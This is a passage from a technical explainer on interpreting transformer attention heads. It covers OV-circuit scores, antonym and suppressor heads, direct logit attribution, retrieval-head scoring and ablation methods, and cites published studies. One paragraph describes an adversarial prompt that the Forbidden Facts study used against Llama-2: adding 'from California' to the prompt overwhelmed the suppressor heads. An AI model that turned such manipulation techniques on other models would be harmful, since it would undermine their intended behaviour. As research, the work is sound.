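| Effect of reading "hot" (and likewise for the other words) | Eigenvalues | Copying score |
|---|---|---|
| Lowers "hot" | −1, −1, −1, −1 | −1 |
| Lowers "hot", raises "cold" | −2, −2, 0, 0 | −1 |
| Raises "cold" only | +1, +1, −1, −1 | 0 |
| Raises "hot" and "cold" equally | +2, +2, 0, 0 | +1 |
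| Raises "hot" | +1, +1, +1, +1 | +1 |

(The scores are for the matrices as they stand. Centring changes the 0 to −1/3 and leaves the others as they are.)

A head that raises "cold" when it attends to "hot" can therefore score −1, 0 or +1, depending on what it does to "hot". We have to look at the entries for particular tokens to learn what a head promotes.

### Copying names

Wang and colleagues tested the name movers in GPT-2 small on names, the tokens that matter for the task. For each of 1,000 samples, they took the residual stream at the position of a name, multiplied it by a head's OV matrix and then by the unembedding, and applied the final layer normalization. This simulates a head that puts all its attention on the name. The copy score is the proportion of samples in which the name's logit is among the five highest.

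All three name movers scored above 95%, compared with less than 20% for an average head. For the negative name movers, L10H7 and L11H10, Wang and colleagues reversed the sign of the OV matrix and ran the same test. The score was 98%, compared with 12% for an average head. Reversing the sign turns the lowest logits into the highest, so 98% means that when one of these heads reads a name, that name is almost always among the five tokens whose logits the head lowers most, out of about 50,000.

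This is much better evidence for a mechanism label than the heads' attention to "Mary", which is strong in both groups. The test also avoids two weaknesses of the eigenvalue score. It uses only names, so thousands of irrelevant tokens can't dominate the average, and it depends on rank, so adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the result. But rank ignores the size of the effect, so a head that raised every name by a tiny amount could score 100% if it raised all other tokens by even less.

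If a head ranked tokens at random, a name would land in the top five about once in 10,000 samples. The baseline averages of up to 20% for copying and 12% for the reversed test therefore mean that some other heads must also copy or suppress names fairly often. A high copy score shows that a head can copy names, but a model may use only some of its name-copying heads on a given task.

### Suppressing a forbidden word

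Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Forbidden Facts*, applied a similar test to suppression in a larger model, Llama-2-7b-chat. They told the model to complete factual statements truthfully but never to say a certain word. Forbidding the correct answer, such as "California" for the location of the Golden Gate Bridge, lowered the model's odds of giving that answer by a factor of more than 1,000 on average, compared with forbidding a wrong answer.

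The components responsible were found by taking each component's output from a prompt that forbade the right answer and substituting it into the final sum on a matching prompt that forbade a wrong one. Out of 1,057 components, 35 were enough to reproduce the full suppression, and 28 of those were attention heads.

Their suppression score measures how each head's OV circuit treats a token that it reads, compared with other tokens:

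$$S = \mathbb{E}_{i \neq j}\left[ R(i \to i) - R(i \to j) \right]$$

Here $R(i \to j)$ is the log-odds of token $j$ after softmax is applied to the OV circuit's output for the embedding of token $i$. The average is over random pairs of different tokens. Subtracting the effect on other tokens works much like centring, so lowering all tokens is not enough to give a head a negative score.

The ten most important heads had a mean score of −1.22, with a standard deviation of 0.80. All the other heads averaged 0.12, with a standard deviation of 0.40. A score of −1.22 means that the odds are about 3.4 times lower for the token the head reads than for a random other token. These ten heads were selected for their effect on the model in the separate substitution test, so their negative OV scores support calling them suppressors.

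The argument is weaker in the other direction, from score to importance, because the model has about 100 times as many other heads as top-ten heads. If the other heads' scores are roughly normally distributed, about 90 of them lie below −0.42, which is only one standard deviation above the mean of the top ten. Most heads with a moderately negative score would therefore not be among the most important for this task.

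Individual heads also vary a good deal. L18H9, the most important head, put 57.1% of its attention on the forbidden word and had a mean score of −2.5. L31H27 was also one of the 35 components, but put just 0.04% of its attention on the word and scored −0.4. L19H13 attended to the word more than L31H27 and had a more suppressive OV circuit, yet it was not among the 35. *Forbidden Facts* concludes that the model's heads suppress the word in different ways, more like a collection of rough heuristics than a single algorithm.

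### Antonym heads in real models

The four-token example has real counterparts. One way to find them is to take 54 pairs of common opposites, such as true/false and hot/cold, and compute the part of each head's OV matrix that links these 108 words to one another. Of these words, an antonym head should give the highest output to the opposite of the one it reads.

In Pythia-1b, an open model with about a billion parameters, L9H1 does this for a little over 60% of the words. Some of its errors come from the word list. The head maps "loud" to "soft", but the list pairs "loud" with "quiet" and "soft" with "hard". Of 13 models with between 70 million and 3 billion parameters, 11 have a head whose matrix shows the antonym pattern on visual inspection. In the two exceptions, Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m, which are among the smaller models, the top-scoring heads raise words from the same category, so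 that "north" raises "north", "south", "east" and "west".

The heads also differ in what they do to the word they read. L15H3 in Pythia-2.8b lowers that word's logit and raises that of its opposite, as in $M_{\text{antonym}}$. Across the models, the largest eigenvalues of antonym heads tend to be negative with almost no imaginary part, a pattern absent from a category head in Pythia-1b. This is possibly because these eigenvalues reverse the directions along which opposites differ, while smaller ones preserve what opposites share, such as north and south both being compass directions. Attempts to isolate and manipulate the reversing directions were inconclusive.

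Ablation partly tests whether the models use these heads. The test text lists pairs of opposites, one pair per line, and the model's loss is measured on the second word of each pair. Replacing a head's output with its average shows how much the model's performance depends on that head. In the four models with the highest-scoring antonym heads, the top head usually had a large effect, and in two of the four it had the largest effect of any head. In the other two, a head with a lower antonym score had a larger effect. That head may have helped compute opposites in combination with other heads, or helped the model recognise the pattern of the list.

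### Reading many relations from the weights

*Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (Elhelo and Geva, 2024) extends this approach to many kinds of relation. Its method, MAPS, scores every head in a model for a chosen relation using only the weights. A relation is a list of token pairs, such as (France, Paris) and (Egypt, Cairo) for "country to capital". The score is the share of pairs in which the second token is among the top $k$ outputs when the head reads the first. For most relations in models with vocabularies of about 50,000 tokens, $k$ is 10, but copying has a stricter test, with $k$ = 1. To find heads that suppress a relation, MAPS reverses the sign of the matrix before ranking the outputs, as Wang and colleagues did with names.

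Elhelo and Geva count a head as implementing a relation if it scores at least 15%, a threshold they chose partly by comparison with randomly initialized heads. A head can therefore be labeled "country to capital" while failing on 85% of the countries tested. A head can also have several such labels, more often in smaller models, so naming it after its best-known relation may leave out other things it does.

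The tests of the method covered 20 relations in six models, including Llama-3.1 70B. One test compared each head's score from the weights with what the head wrote when the model processed sentences such as "This is a document about England". In Llama-3.1 8B, the correlation was 0.85 for country to capital and 0.86 for antonyms. With each head forced to attend only to the word in question, the correlations were 0.85 and 0.90. This forced version mainly tests whether a token's embedding is a good substitute for what the residual stream holds by the time it reaches the head, and for most relations it apparently is.

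The correlation was weaker for some relations. For "word to last letter", it was 0.67 with forced attention but 0.36 with normal attention. For "product by company", it was below 0.5 in both cases. Elhelo and Geva suggest that some heads may switch between operations depending on the context, which a score computed from the weights can't detect.

They also set the outputs of the top-scoring heads for a relation to zero and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing random heads. The table gives the proportion of correct answers for five of the relations. The last column shows how the same removals affected control tasks that use other relations.

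| Relation | Intact model | Relation heads removed | Random heads removed | Control tasks, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.89 → 0.90 |
| Name copying | 1.00 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.90 → 0.92 |
| Copying | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.95 → 0.88 |
| Adjective to comparative | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.92 → 0.63 |
| Word to first letter | 0.91 | 0.34 | 0.87 | 0.91 → 0.74 |

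When the heads for capitals were removed, the model lost all ability to name capitals but did no worse on other tasks. The heads for comparatives were less specific, and removing them also caused many errors on other tasks. The experiments removed heads in groups of up to 150 in most models and up to 250 in Llama-3.1 70B, so they support the ranking as a whole more than the label of any single head.

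Testing heads against a list of relations can find only the operations on that list, so MAPS has a second mode that starts from a head and looks for the most prominent token pairs in its matrix. Elhelo and Geva choose the tokens whose embeddings $W_O W_V$ stretches most relative to their original length, then take the highest outputs for those tokens. They don't simply take the largest entries in the matrix because this favours tokens with long embedding vectors, and many of the entries may come from a single token. In GPT-2 xl the two procedures give almost entirely different lists, with an average overlap of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4o then describes any pattern it finds in the token pairs. It produced descriptions for 62% of the heads in GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B, including one for a head that maps a unit of time to a longer one, from day to month and from month to year.

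Human judges found most of these descriptions plausible. But the two lists overlap so little that a description depends heavily on which entries the describer sees, so it is better treated as a hypothesis about the head than as a finished label.

### Previous-token heads that write different things

Heads with the same attention pattern can have OV matrices that differ in content as well as sign. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) examined a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The clearest previous-token head in layer 1, L1H1, puts around 60% of its attention on the previous token, but several other heads in the layer also attend strongly to recent tokens. The researchers split the weights into small parts and found one part of the query weights, spread across several heads, that drives this shared attention. When they removed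 it, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended to them.

Bushnaq and colleagues then asked whether these heads were all moving the same information. A head's OV matrix passes information through a small value vector, so the head can read from and write to only small subspaces (sets of directions) of the residual stream. They measured how much these subspaces overlap between heads, giving more weight to directions in which the data vary, and compared the results with random matrices. They left out L1H4, which had little previous-token behaviour.

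The subspaces that the heads read from overlapped about as much as random ones or slightly less, while those they wrote to overlapped about as much as random ones or slightly more. Bushnaq and colleagues call these effects very weak and tentatively conclude that the heads "largely seem to write to different subspaces", with a little redundancy. L1H1 and L1H2 are a partial exception because their whole OV matrices are more similar than expected by chance, but even these two seem to write to quite different subspaces.

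If that is right, "previous-token head" accurately describes the attention pattern of several heads that pass on different information about the previous token. One advantage of this arrangement is that several heads together can read more of the residual stream than a single head could. The evidence comes from one layer of one small model and doesn't identify what each head passes on.

Comparing subspaces also ignores sign. If one head writes a vector $v$ and another writes $-v$, their write subspaces are identical but their effects are opposite. Determining whether heads with overlapping write subspaces reinforce or cancel each other requires examining their full OV matrices or their outputs.

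### Early heads and the first MLP

Interpreting a head through the full OV matrix assumes that the head writes directly to the logits. This assumption is weakest in early layers, where later components use much of what a head writes. For a previous-token head that serves an induction head, for example, the entries in $M$ could look meaningless even though the model depends on the head. This may partly explain why Katz and Belinkov's overlap was low in early layers, and why Elhelo and Geva found relation heads mostly in the middle and upper ones. Early heads may perform equally definite operations that don't show up as pairs of tokens.

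For such heads it is more useful to compare what one head writes with what another reads. Elhage and colleagues measure this for an earlier head 1 and the keys of a later head 2 with the composition score

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{(2)}\, W_{OV}^{(1)} \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{(2)} \rVert_F\, \lVert W_{OV}^{(1)} \rVert_F}$$

where $W_{OV}$ is $W_O W_V$, $W_{QK}$ is the corresponding product of the query and key weights, and $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. A high score means that the later head's keys are sensitive to what the earlier head writes. The measure is easy to get wrong. A software bug in the original work produced a diagram in which the induction heads seemed to depend only on one previous-token head. The corrected version showed that two of them also used a head that attends to the last several tokens.

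In *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) propose an alternative to the composition score, based on the angles between the subspaces that the heads' weights span. They report that it reproduces the known connections between heads in the Mary-and-John task more clearly. Neither measure shows whether the earlier head increases or decreases the later head's attention to a position.

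The input side of $M$ has a similar problem, since most heads never receive a bare embedding. In GPT-2, earlier layers have already changed the vector for "Mary" before it reaches a name mover in layer 9, and much of the change seems to come from the first MLP. Wang and colleagues therefore used the residual stream after the first MLP in place of the embedding. The search for antonym heads did the same, and gave usable results only when it included both the first attention layer and the first MLP. The suppression score in *Forbidden Facts* uses plain embeddings, even for heads in layer 18 and beyond. A weak score could therefore mean that the head doesn't suppress the token, or that the embedding is a poor approximation of the head's actual input.

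### Normalization and biases

Layer normalization subtracts the mean of a vector, divides by its standard deviation, multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight and adds a learned bias. Elhage and colleagues point out that everything except the division can be absorbed into neighbouring matrices. The division matters less for signs, because the standard deviation is always positive, so at any given value it makes a head's contribution larger or smaller without reversing it. But the learned weights stretch some coordinates more than others, so an analysis that leaves them out can get the sign of a dot product wrong.

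The division does affect comparisons of size, both between prompts and between heads in different layers. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* compares two values for each head's direct effect in GPT-2 small, one calculated from dot products and one measured. The two disagreed in the ordinary model but agreed in a version without layer normalization.

Attention weights sum to one, so a value bias adds the same vector to a head's output wherever the head attends. The bias can't change how the output differs between attending to "Mary" and attending to "John", but it can change the head's total effect on either name. Elhelo and Geva leave biases out of the matrix but include the value bias when they measure the heads' outputs on real text.

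### When the head is active

A column of $M$ describes the head's effect when it attends to that token, but the OV weights don't determine when it does so. In one small character-level transformer, a head in the last layer raises the logit of the closing bracket when it attends to an opening one, and lowers the logit of the opening bracket when it attends to a closing one. From these entries, the head appears to complete brackets. On a handful of test sentences, though, it attended to the most recent bracket whether or not that bracket still needed closing, so its attention didn't supply the input that the task requires.

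The separation between the two circuits also limits what a single head can express, because the current token affects how much the head attends to another token but not which outputs that token promotes. Elhage and colleagues describe a head that helps complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Reading "keep" has to raise both "mind" and "bay", so the head also makes "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" more likely. An entry that links "keep" to "bay" therefore describes the weights correctly but is little evidence of whether the head is helping in a particular sentence.

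*Forbidden Facts* used this gap to attack Llama-2. Some suppressor heads, such as L27H29, tend to attend to "California" even when it isn't the forbidden word. When the forbidden word was "floor", the model gave "California" as the location of the Golden Gate Bridge with a probability of 96.3%. Adding "from California" to the description of the assistant at the start of the prompt cut this to 17.7%, and "San Francisco" became the top answer. Replacing only the top suppressor head's output with its output from the original prompt put "California" back in first place, at 37.3%. The weights were the same throughout, and only the prompt changed what the heads read and how much of it reached the output.

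## Evidence from activations: what a head writes on a given prompt

An attention pattern shows which positions a head reads on a prompt, and an OV matrix shows what the head would write if it read a given token. Direct logit attribution (DLA) combines the two by measuring how much one head's output on an actual prompt contributes directly to a token's logit.

### Splitting a head's effect by source position

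The direct effect of a head is a sum over the positions it reads, so we can keep the terms separate instead of adding them up. For a head at position $t$, the contribution of source position $j$ to the logit of $y$ is

$$c_j(y) = a(t,j)\; (W_O^{\top} u_y) \cdot (W_V x_j)$$

This is the same term as in the earlier formula, rearranged to make it cheap to compute. *Who is In Charge?* (2025) sets out the procedure as pseudocode:

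1. Run the model once on the prompt and save every head's attention weights and value vectors $W_V x_j$.
2. For each head, multiply the unembedding vector $u_y$ by the transpose of $W_O$. The result is a short vector in the same space as the head's value vectors.
3. Take its dot product with each value vector and multiply by the attention weight on that position.

Here $x_j$ is the actual residual stream at position $j$, including everything earlier layers have added, so we don't need to assume that the token's embedding is a good substitute for it.

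In an invented example, a head at the end of the sentence about Mary and John adds 6 to the logit of any name per unit of attention. Its effect on the logit difference breaks down as follows.

| Position read | Attention | Change in "Mary" | Change in "John" | Mary minus John |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | 0.5 | +3.0 | 0 | +3.0 |
| First "John" | 0.2 | 0 | +1.2 | −1.2 |
| Second "John" | 0.1 | 0 | +0.6 | −0.6 |
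| Everything else | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1.0 | +3.0 | +1.8 | +1.2 |

A head that put 0.2 of its attention on "Mary" and ignored "John" would also give a total of +1.2. The split shows that this head is stronger and promotes both names.

In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) used this split to sort heads by where their useful output comes from. They ran Pythia-2.8b on 106 factual prompts, such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", and divided each head's contribution to the correct answer between the subject ("The Colosseum") and the relation ("is in the country of"). On average over the prompts for one relation, a subject head gets over 10 times as much of its contribution from the subject as from the relation, and a relation head gets over 10 times as much from the relation as from the subject. The remaining heads are "mixed".

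Subject heads boost facts about the subject whether or not the prompt asks for them, so they boost "basketball" even in "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Relation heads boost many countries at once, with little regard to the subject. A mixed head does some of each, and its total alone wouldn't show that it adds two different things from two places. Attention patterns mostly agreed with these types, although Chughtai and colleagues didn't use the patterns to define them. They describe the cut-off of 10 as somewhat arbitrary. The ratio also ignores sign, so a head that contributed −11 from the subject and −1 from the relation would count as a subject head too. A label based on the ratio therefore needs to include the sign.

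### Four ways to change "Mary minus John"

Researchers often apply DLA to a logit difference by replacing $u_y$ with $u_{\text{Mary}} - u_{\text{John}}$. This gives each head a single signed number, but the sign has two possible explanations. Suppose the correct answer is Mary, and a head puts half its attention on one name, raises or lowers that name's logit by 4 per unit of attention, and affects nothing else. The head scores +2 if it attends to Mary and raises the Mary logit, but also if it attends to John and lowers the John logit.

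| Name read | What the head does to it | Change in "Mary" | Change in "John" | Mary minus John |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | Promotes | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| Mary | Suppresses | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| John | Promotes | 0 | +2 | −2 |
| John | Suppresses | 0 | −2 | +2 |

A contribution of −2 to the Mary-minus-John logit difference can come from a head that suppresses Mary or from one that promotes John. The second may be an ordinary copying head that attends to the wrong name, and labeling it a suppressor would get the sign of its OV circuit wrong. A positive contribution is equally ambiguous, because it can come from promoting Mary or suppressing John.

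Splitting the head's output by source position usually resolves this. If the −2 comes from the position of "Mary", and the logit for "Mary" fell while the logit for "John" stayed level, the head suppresses what it reads. Both checks are necessary because a head could also read "Mary" and raise "John", just as an antonym head reads "hot" and raises "cold". Wang and colleagues' plots for L10H7 help distinguish these cases because they show the head's effect on each name separately.

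The separate logits should be centred, like the entries of an OV matrix. The logit difference misses any head that raises both names equally. Chughtai and colleagues therefore criticise the standard analysis of the task for leaving out how GPT-2 small predicts that a name should come next. In their data, the contrast "Italy minus Spain" would hide most of the relation heads, because those heads raise the logits of both countries by similar amounts.

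We can't interpret a DLA result such as "+2" without knowing whether it refers to Mary's raw logit, Mary's logit relative to the average token's, or Mary's logit relative to John's.

### Finding retrieval heads by what they write

Attribution by source can also pick out heads from the thousands in a large model. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) applies it to retrieval heads, which find relevant information in a long context. Researchers usually look for these heads by hiding a short statement (the "needle") in a long text and asking the model about it. An earlier detector by Wu and colleagues (2025) rewards literal copying, because it credits a head when the position it attends to most is inside the needle and holds the same token that the model generates.

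NoLiMa, a benchmark from 2025, asks questions that share few words with the needle, so the model has to use its meaning. In the paper's example, the model must answer "Yuki" and the relevant part of the text is "Eiffel Tower". One head puts 0.30 of its attention on "Eiffel Tower", but its output there is at right angles to the unembedding vector for "Yuki", so it contributes about 0. A second head attends with a weight of only 0.08 and contributes 1.3. A detector based on attention prefers the first head, and one based on DLA prefers the second. (The numbers are illustrative.)

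Logit-Contribution Scoring, or LOCOS, turns this comparison into a score. If the needle has $n$ tokens and the head can read $N$ positions in total, then

$$S = \text{mean}\left[\; \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{needle}} c_j(y) \;-\; \frac{n}{N-n} \sum_{j \,\notin\, \text{needle}} c_j(y) \;\right]$$

where $y$ is the correct answer token. The mean is over all the steps at which the model generates part of the correct answer, on prompts where its answer overlaps enough with the reference. The fraction in front of the second sum scales it down to a stretch of text as long as the needle. A head that raises "Yuki" by the same amount from every position therefore scores zero.

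Gema and colleagues tested the ranking by disabling the top heads and measuring ROUGE-L, which scores the overlap between the model's answer and the reference from 0 to 1. These are the results for Qwen3-8B on 800 new prompts, where the intact model scored 0.401.

| How the 50 disabled heads were chosen | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| LOCOS | 0.000 |
| Attention to the needle, with the same contrast as LOCOS | 0.148 |
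| Token matching, scored on literal questions | 0.292 |
| Token matching, scored on NoLiMa | 0.337 |

Disabling random heads left the score between 0.358 and 0.402, regardless of how many were disabled. Disabling only five heads chosen by LOCOS lowered it to 0.321, while disabling five chosen by token matching left it slightly above the intact model's score.

The most informative comparison is the attention-only control, which replaces $c_j(y)$ with the attention weight $a(t,j)$ and keeps the rest of the formula. The score was 0.292 with the best token-matching detector, 0.148 with this control, and zero once the OV circuit was added. About half of the improvement over the token-matching detector therefore came from comparing the needle with the rest of the text, which needs no information about what a head writes.

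Results in the other models were mixed. On Qwen3-32B, disabling the top 50 LOCOS heads did far more damage than disabling the top 50 from the attention-only control (scores of 0.077 and 0.346). It also did more damage on Gemma-3-12B, while the damage was about equal on Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3.1-32B. On Gemma-3-27B, disabling the control's heads did more damage, both at 20 heads (0.118, compared with 0.369 for LOCOS) and at 50.

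The Gemma result may arise because later layers transform what these heads write. To test this, Gema and colleagues replaced the direct projection with a tuned lens, a linear map trained to predict the final logits from an earlier layer. This closed much of the gap when they disabled many heads, but worsened the choice of the first few heads. They conclude that in this model, attention to the needle is a better guide to causal importance than either of their measures of what the heads write.

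The method used to disable heads may also favour the control. It replaced each head's query vector with an average rather than replacing the head's output, so the head still wrote to the residual stream but no longer used the question to select where to attend. This mainly tests whether the model depends on the head attending to the right place, which is close to what the attention-only score measures.

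Other tests support calling the top heads retrieval heads, at least as a group. Arithmetic and recall of facts, such as which country Paris is in, stayed near normal when these heads were disabled. On Qwen3-8B, disabling them cut accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs, and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong, which requires tracking objects through a story. But across six models and these two benchmarks, LOCOS heads were the most damaging ones to disable in only 6 of 12 cases.

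"Non-literal" is harder to defend as a label for these heads, because disabling them also reduced literal retrieval in five of the six models, though by less. The evidence for individual heads is also weak. When Gema and colleagues ranked heads by patching each one separately, only 2 of the top 10 on Qwen3-8B and 3 of the top 10 on Gemma-3-12B were also in the LOCOS top 10.

### What a negative LOCOS score means

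Unlike an attention score, a LOCOS score can be negative. The paper's main text describes a negative score as a sign that a head's contribution to the correct answer comes mostly from outside the needle. But the score is a difference between two signed numbers, so quite different heads can have the same score.

| From the needle | From elsewhere (scaled) | Score | What the head does to the answer's logit |
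|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | −2 | Lowers it when reading the needle |
| +1 | +3 | −2 | Raises it from both places, more from elsewhere |
| +3 | 0 | +3 | Raises it when reading the needle |
| 0 | −3 | +3 | Lowers it when reading elsewhere |

The first two heads both score −2, but the first reads the needle and suppresses the answer, while the second promotes the answer and relies more on the surrounding text. A negative score therefore doesn't distinguish suppression from reading elsewhere. An appendix to the paper acknowledges part of this ambiguity, noting that heads of the first kind score negative. The last two rows show that a positive score is ambiguous in the same way.

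"Mostly from outside the needle" is also misleading because the score compares contributions per token, which is little guide to where most of the effect comes from. In the paper's worked example, again with illustrative numbers, a 12-token needle in a 3,000-token context contributes 4.7 to the logit of "Yuki", and the other 2,988 tokens contribute 58.3, more than 90% of the head's total. Scaled to 12 tokens, the 58.3 becomes 0.23, so the head scores about +4.5.

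This matters for one of the paper's controls. LOCOS picks heads that push towards the answer, so disabling them could hurt performance even if they retrieve nothing. To address this, Gema and colleagues disabled the 50 heads with the most negative scores, which they describe as pushing strongly towards the answer from other positions. Performance stayed close to that with random heads disabled. But if many of those 50 heads are suppressors, they weren't pushing towards the answer, and we would expect disabling them to do no harm. The control would be more convincing if it used only heads with a positive contribution from outside the needle. Publishing the two sums separately for each head would make those heads easy to identify.

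### Heads that both promote and suppress

Some heads don't fit the label "suppressor" or "promoter", even with the right contrast and a separate figure for each source. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) describes a clear case in a transformer that fills in Sudoku grids. One head attends to digits already placed in a group of three neighbouring columns. If a column already contains a 7, the head lowers the logit of 7 for every cell in that column and slightly raises it in the other two. If the column has no 7, the head raises the logit of 7 throughout the column. Each label would describe only half of this behaviour, so a more accurate one would include the condition, for example "lowers digits already placed in the column and raises missing ones".

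In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, Yan and Jia (2025) looked for similar behaviour in much larger models. They asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct to list three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor. To list Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou, a model has to recall Chinese cities and avoid repeating the ones it has already named.

Their method, Token Lens, takes everything that the heads in one layer read from a chosen word and converts it into logits. Averaged over the models and datasets, attention to the subject ("China") had opposite effects on the subject's own logit at different depths, raising it in the middle layers and lowering it from about layer 28. Attention to previous answers lowered the logits of those answers in the last layers. The MLPs raised the logits of all three answers, including ones the model had already given, and later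 helped to lower the logits of the repeats.

Token Lens combines all the heads in a layer, so Yan and Jia ran a separate analysis for single heads. For each prompt, they converted a head's output into logits for the subject and the three answers. They counted the head as promoting a word if the word's logit was more than one standard deviation above the average for heads in the same layer, and as suppressing it if the logit was more than one standard deviation below. A head counted as promoting on a prompt if it promoted any of these four words, and as suppressing if it suppressed any of them, so one head could do both on the same prompt.

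Heads that promoted more often also tended to suppress more often. Yan and Jia conclude that most heads do both, and that recalling answers and avoiding repeats may not be independent. If promoters and suppressors were separate groups, we would expect heads that often promote to rarely suppress.

The result is good evidence against sorting every head into one of two groups, but there are several reasons not to read it as showing that heads change their effect on a given word:

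- **The words can differ.** A head that lowers "Beijing" and raises "Guangzhou" counts as doing both, although it may be following one consistent rule against repetition.
- **The threshold is relative.** In a layer where heads raise a word by 3 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5, a head that raises it by 1 counts as suppressing it.
- **Large outputs cross both thresholds.** A head that writes a lot will often land far from the average in either direction, while a head that writes little rarely will. This alone could produce a positive correlation.

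Both rates were also low for most heads, so these heads seldom did either by this definition. A table of each head's average effect on each word, split by the word the head reads, would be more useful than the two rates. The distinction between "writers" and "cancellers" is based on a separate question, whether the sign of a head's effect stays the same from one task to another.

### Frozen normalization

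Researchers hold the final layer normalization fixed by saving the scaling factor from the original run and applying it to each head's output. But if a head were removed, the norm of the residual stream would change, and the model would also rescale the outputs of all the other components.

*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* measures the resulting error in GPT-2 small. It finds each head's true direct effect by subtracting the head's output from the final residual stream and recomputing the normalization. Over 1,000 sequences, DLA differed from the true effect on average by 49% of the true effect's average size, with a 95% interval from 30% to 66%.

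A short calculation shows how the gap can affect the sign. Leaving out biases, let $D$ be the dot product of the final residual stream with the Mary-minus-John direction, and $d$ the part of $D$ that comes from one head. Let $\sigma$ be the scaling factor with the head present and $\sigma'$ the factor without it. Then

$$\text{DLA} = \frac{d}{\sigma}, \qquad \text{true direct effect} = \frac{D}{\sigma} - \frac{D-d}{\sigma'}$$

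Suppose $D$ = 3.56, $\sigma$ = 1 and $\sigma'$ = 0.95. For a head with $d$ = 2, DLA gives +2, close to the true effect of +1.92. For a head with $d$ = 0.1, DLA gives +0.1, but the true effect is −0.08. The second head pushes slightly towards Mary, but it also lengthens the residual stream, which shrinks the contributions of the other components that favour her.

Even the sign of a small contribution is therefore unreliable, but large contributions are usually reliable. The part of the error due to rescaling grows with the size of $D$, so it is probably smaller for a logit difference than for the single logits in the 49% figure, which can be much further from zero.

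### What later layers do with the output

A more serious limit is that DLA does not account for what later layers do with a head's output. Heads that act through later heads, like the four in layers 7 and 8 of GPT-2 small, can be important even when their direct contribution is near zero. A head can also appear to contribute a lot even though later heads erase what it wrote.

Janiak, Rager and colleagues found such a head in the four-layer model GELU-4L, as reported in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023). They tracked how much of each head's output remained later in the residual stream. The output of L0H2 was almost fully present until the end of layer 1, but only 12% remained after the attention heads in layer 2. Six of the eight heads in that layer were writing in the opposite direction. When the researchers stopped those heads from reading L0H2's output through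 their value vectors, 91% of it remained, so the heads were responding to what L0H2 had written.

On text from the training data, DLA attributed opposite effects on the model's top two predictions to L0H2 and the six erasing heads. Their contributions had a correlation of −0.70, and the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of L0H2's apparent contribution on average. Someone who looked only at these numbers might label L0H2 a promoter and the other six suppressors, even though much of what the heads did was L0H2 writing something and the others erasing it.

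Janiak and colleagues also built prompts where L0H2 appears to help, such as "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model completes with "bottom". DLA showed that L0H2 contributed more to "bottom" than to "top". This was still true when they replaced the head's input with unrelated text, so the effect can't have depended on the sentence. The same replacement greatly changed the results for four other heads with large contributions on these prompts.

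Janiak and colleagues recommend averaging DLA over prompts with different correct answers, so that a fixed preference for particular words cancels out, and then using activation patching as a follow-up. Their example comes from one head in a small model, and it isn't clear how common erasure is elsewhere. They also chose the prompts to expose the problem, so the example doesn't show how often DLA is misleading on ordinary text.

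### Positions and sources of information

Splitting a head's contribution by position shows which position the head read information from, but the information may have originated elsewhere. Yan and Jia found that in the last layers, attention from the final token to itself promoted all three answers, most strongly the one due next. In a query about Chinese cities, that token might be only the "1." at the start of the list, but earlier layers had gathered the information there.

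Chughtai and colleagues saw a milder version in their mixed heads, which often favoured the correct country even when reading "is in the country of", apparently because earlier layers had already moved information about the Colosseum onto those words. They consider the split mostly sensible for short prompts but warn that it may mislead in longer ones, where a model has more opportunity to store information on intermediate tokens. The same caution applies to *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026), which sums contributions over whole spans of a prompt to compare the influence of two input sources. If earlier layers have copied some of one span's content into the other, DLA attributes that content to the span it was copied into.

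## Evidence from removing a head

Direct logit attribution measures only a head's direct effect on the logits. Ablation also captures the head's effect through later layers. The experimenter removes the head's output, runs the rest of the model normally, and measures how the prediction changes. This is the usual test of whether a model depends on a head, but both the size and the sign of the change can be misleading.

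### Zero ablation and mean ablation

Zero ablation sets a head's output to the zero vector. Mean ablation replaces it with the head's average output over a set of reference prompts. Suppose that on a given prompt the head adds $c$ to the logit of the correct answer, and that its average output would add $\bar{c}$. If no other component changes, the logit changes by

$$\Delta_{\text{zero}} = -c, \qquad \Delta_{\text{mean}} = -(c - \bar{c})$$

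Zero ablation gives the simpler prediction. Removing a head that promotes the answer should lower the answer's logit, and removing one that suppresses it should raise the logit. For example, if a head adds 2 to the logit for "Mary", removing it should lower that logit by 2.

Mean ablation gives the same prediction when $\bar{c}$ is close to zero, but may give a different one otherwise. If a head adds 1 to the answer's logit on this prompt and its average output would add 3, mean ablation raises the logit by 2, even though the head is a promoter. If the head writes the same vector on every prompt, mean ablation changes nothing, even if the model depends on that vector.

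Wang and colleagues chose mean ablation over zero ablation for GPT-2 small because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may rely on a head's average output as a constant. Zero ablation also gave them noisy results.

Mean ablation keeps whatever the reference prompts have in common and removes what varies between them, so the choice of prompts determines what the experiment tests. For the sentences about Mary and John, Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with the same template but three unrelated names. Averaging over ordinary task sentences would have kept the information that one name occurs twice, which helps the model solve the task.

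A third version, resample ablation, replaces the head's output with its output on another text chosen at random. The replacement is an output the head actually produces, but the result varies with the text drawn, so a stable average takes many draws.

### Why a matching sign is weak evidence

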